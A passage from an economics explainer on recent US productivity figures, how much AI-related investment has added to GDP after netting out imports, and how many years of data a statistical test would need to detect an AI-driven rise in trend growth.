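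Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, though by only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Nonfarm output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Both figures predate the upward revision to GDP, which should add a few tenths of a point to the yearly rate if hours worked stay the same. That would put productivity growth near its 1947–2007 average of 2.3 percent.

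### AI investment and AI use

AI can raise GDP by leading firms to build data centres or by helping people produce more. Only higher productivity could keep growth high, since construction adds to growth only while spending on it is rising. The effect visible so far is small and comes mostly from construction and the stock market.

Spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment was about 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, which was 1.3 percent of GDP above its 2015–22 trend. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports. GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians count a firm's purchase of a foreign server as investment and then subtract the same amount as an import. The remaining quarter of the extra spending adds about 0.3 percent to GDP. Furman's simulation with the Federal Reserve's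 main economic model gives the same figure after allowing for knock-on effects and higher interest rates. Including the spending encouraged by the rise in AI companies' share prices, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6 percent since mid-2024, or less than 0.3 percentage points a year.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, gives a much higher estimate of 1.3 percentage points for AI investment's contribution to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). An effect that large is hard to believe unless most of the equipment is made in the United States. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the revised third-quarter figures, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI-related investment added. Furman's estimate is more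 credible, though it comes from a single model and depends on the import share.

The boom has also hurt other parts of the economy. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Using his model, Furman estimates that if the boom ended and AI companies' shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

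The evidence on AI use is thinner. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on productivity across the economy is small so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Furman thinks a small gain from AI use is beginning to appear but calls the signs debatable. Firms that are reorganising around AI may also be making investments that don't appear in the statistics, as in the J-curve, so the true gain could be somewhat larger. None of this would show that AI has changed the trend.

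### How long a trend break would take to show

Even if AI had already raised the underlying growth rate by a full point, the GDP figures could not yet reveal it. Suppose growth in GDP per person varies from year to year with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points, roughly the post-war norm, and the old average is known. The average of $n$ years then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A rise of $\delta$ points reaches the usual 5 percent level of significance when it equals 1.96 standard errors, which gives

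$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

For a rise from 2 to 3 percent, $n$ is about 15 years. Even then, the chance of detecting the rise is only about one half, because growth in the sampled years may happen to be low. An 80 percent chance requires replacing 1.96 with 2.8 in the formula, which doubles $n$.

| Growth rises from 2 percent to | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80 percent chance |
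|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 61 | 126 |
| 3% | 15 | 31 |
| 4% | 4 | 8 |
| 5% | 2 | 3–4 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

These waits are slightly too short, because the old average is not known exactly. With 75 years of earlier data, a 15-year wait becomes 19 years. A change is easier to detect in output per hour, whose growth varies by only about 1.3 percentage points a year. A one-point rise in that growth would have an even chance of being detected after about seven years. Forecasters took about five years to recognise the somewhat larger rise that began in 1995.

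A jump in growth to 10 percent would stand out within a year, since it is four standard deviations above the old average. But it would not prove that the change was lasting. Growth was also very fast during the Second World War, and by 1947 much of the gain in income had disappeared.

AI might also raise growth gradually, which would delay detection. If the growth rate rose by 0.1 points every year, the average would become significantly different from 2 percent only after about 18 years, when growth had reached 3.8 percent. If it rose by a full point every year, the difference would become significant in the fourth year, with growth at about 6 percent.

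The survey's first forecasts, for 2025–29, will be hard to score because a five-year average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the economists' medians range only from 2.0 percent in the slow scenario to 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Average growth of 2.6 percent would be consistent with either. For 2045–49, the AI experts' rapid forecast of 5.3 percent is far enough from the economists' 2.5 percent that five years of data could distinguish them, but those data will not be complete until 2050.
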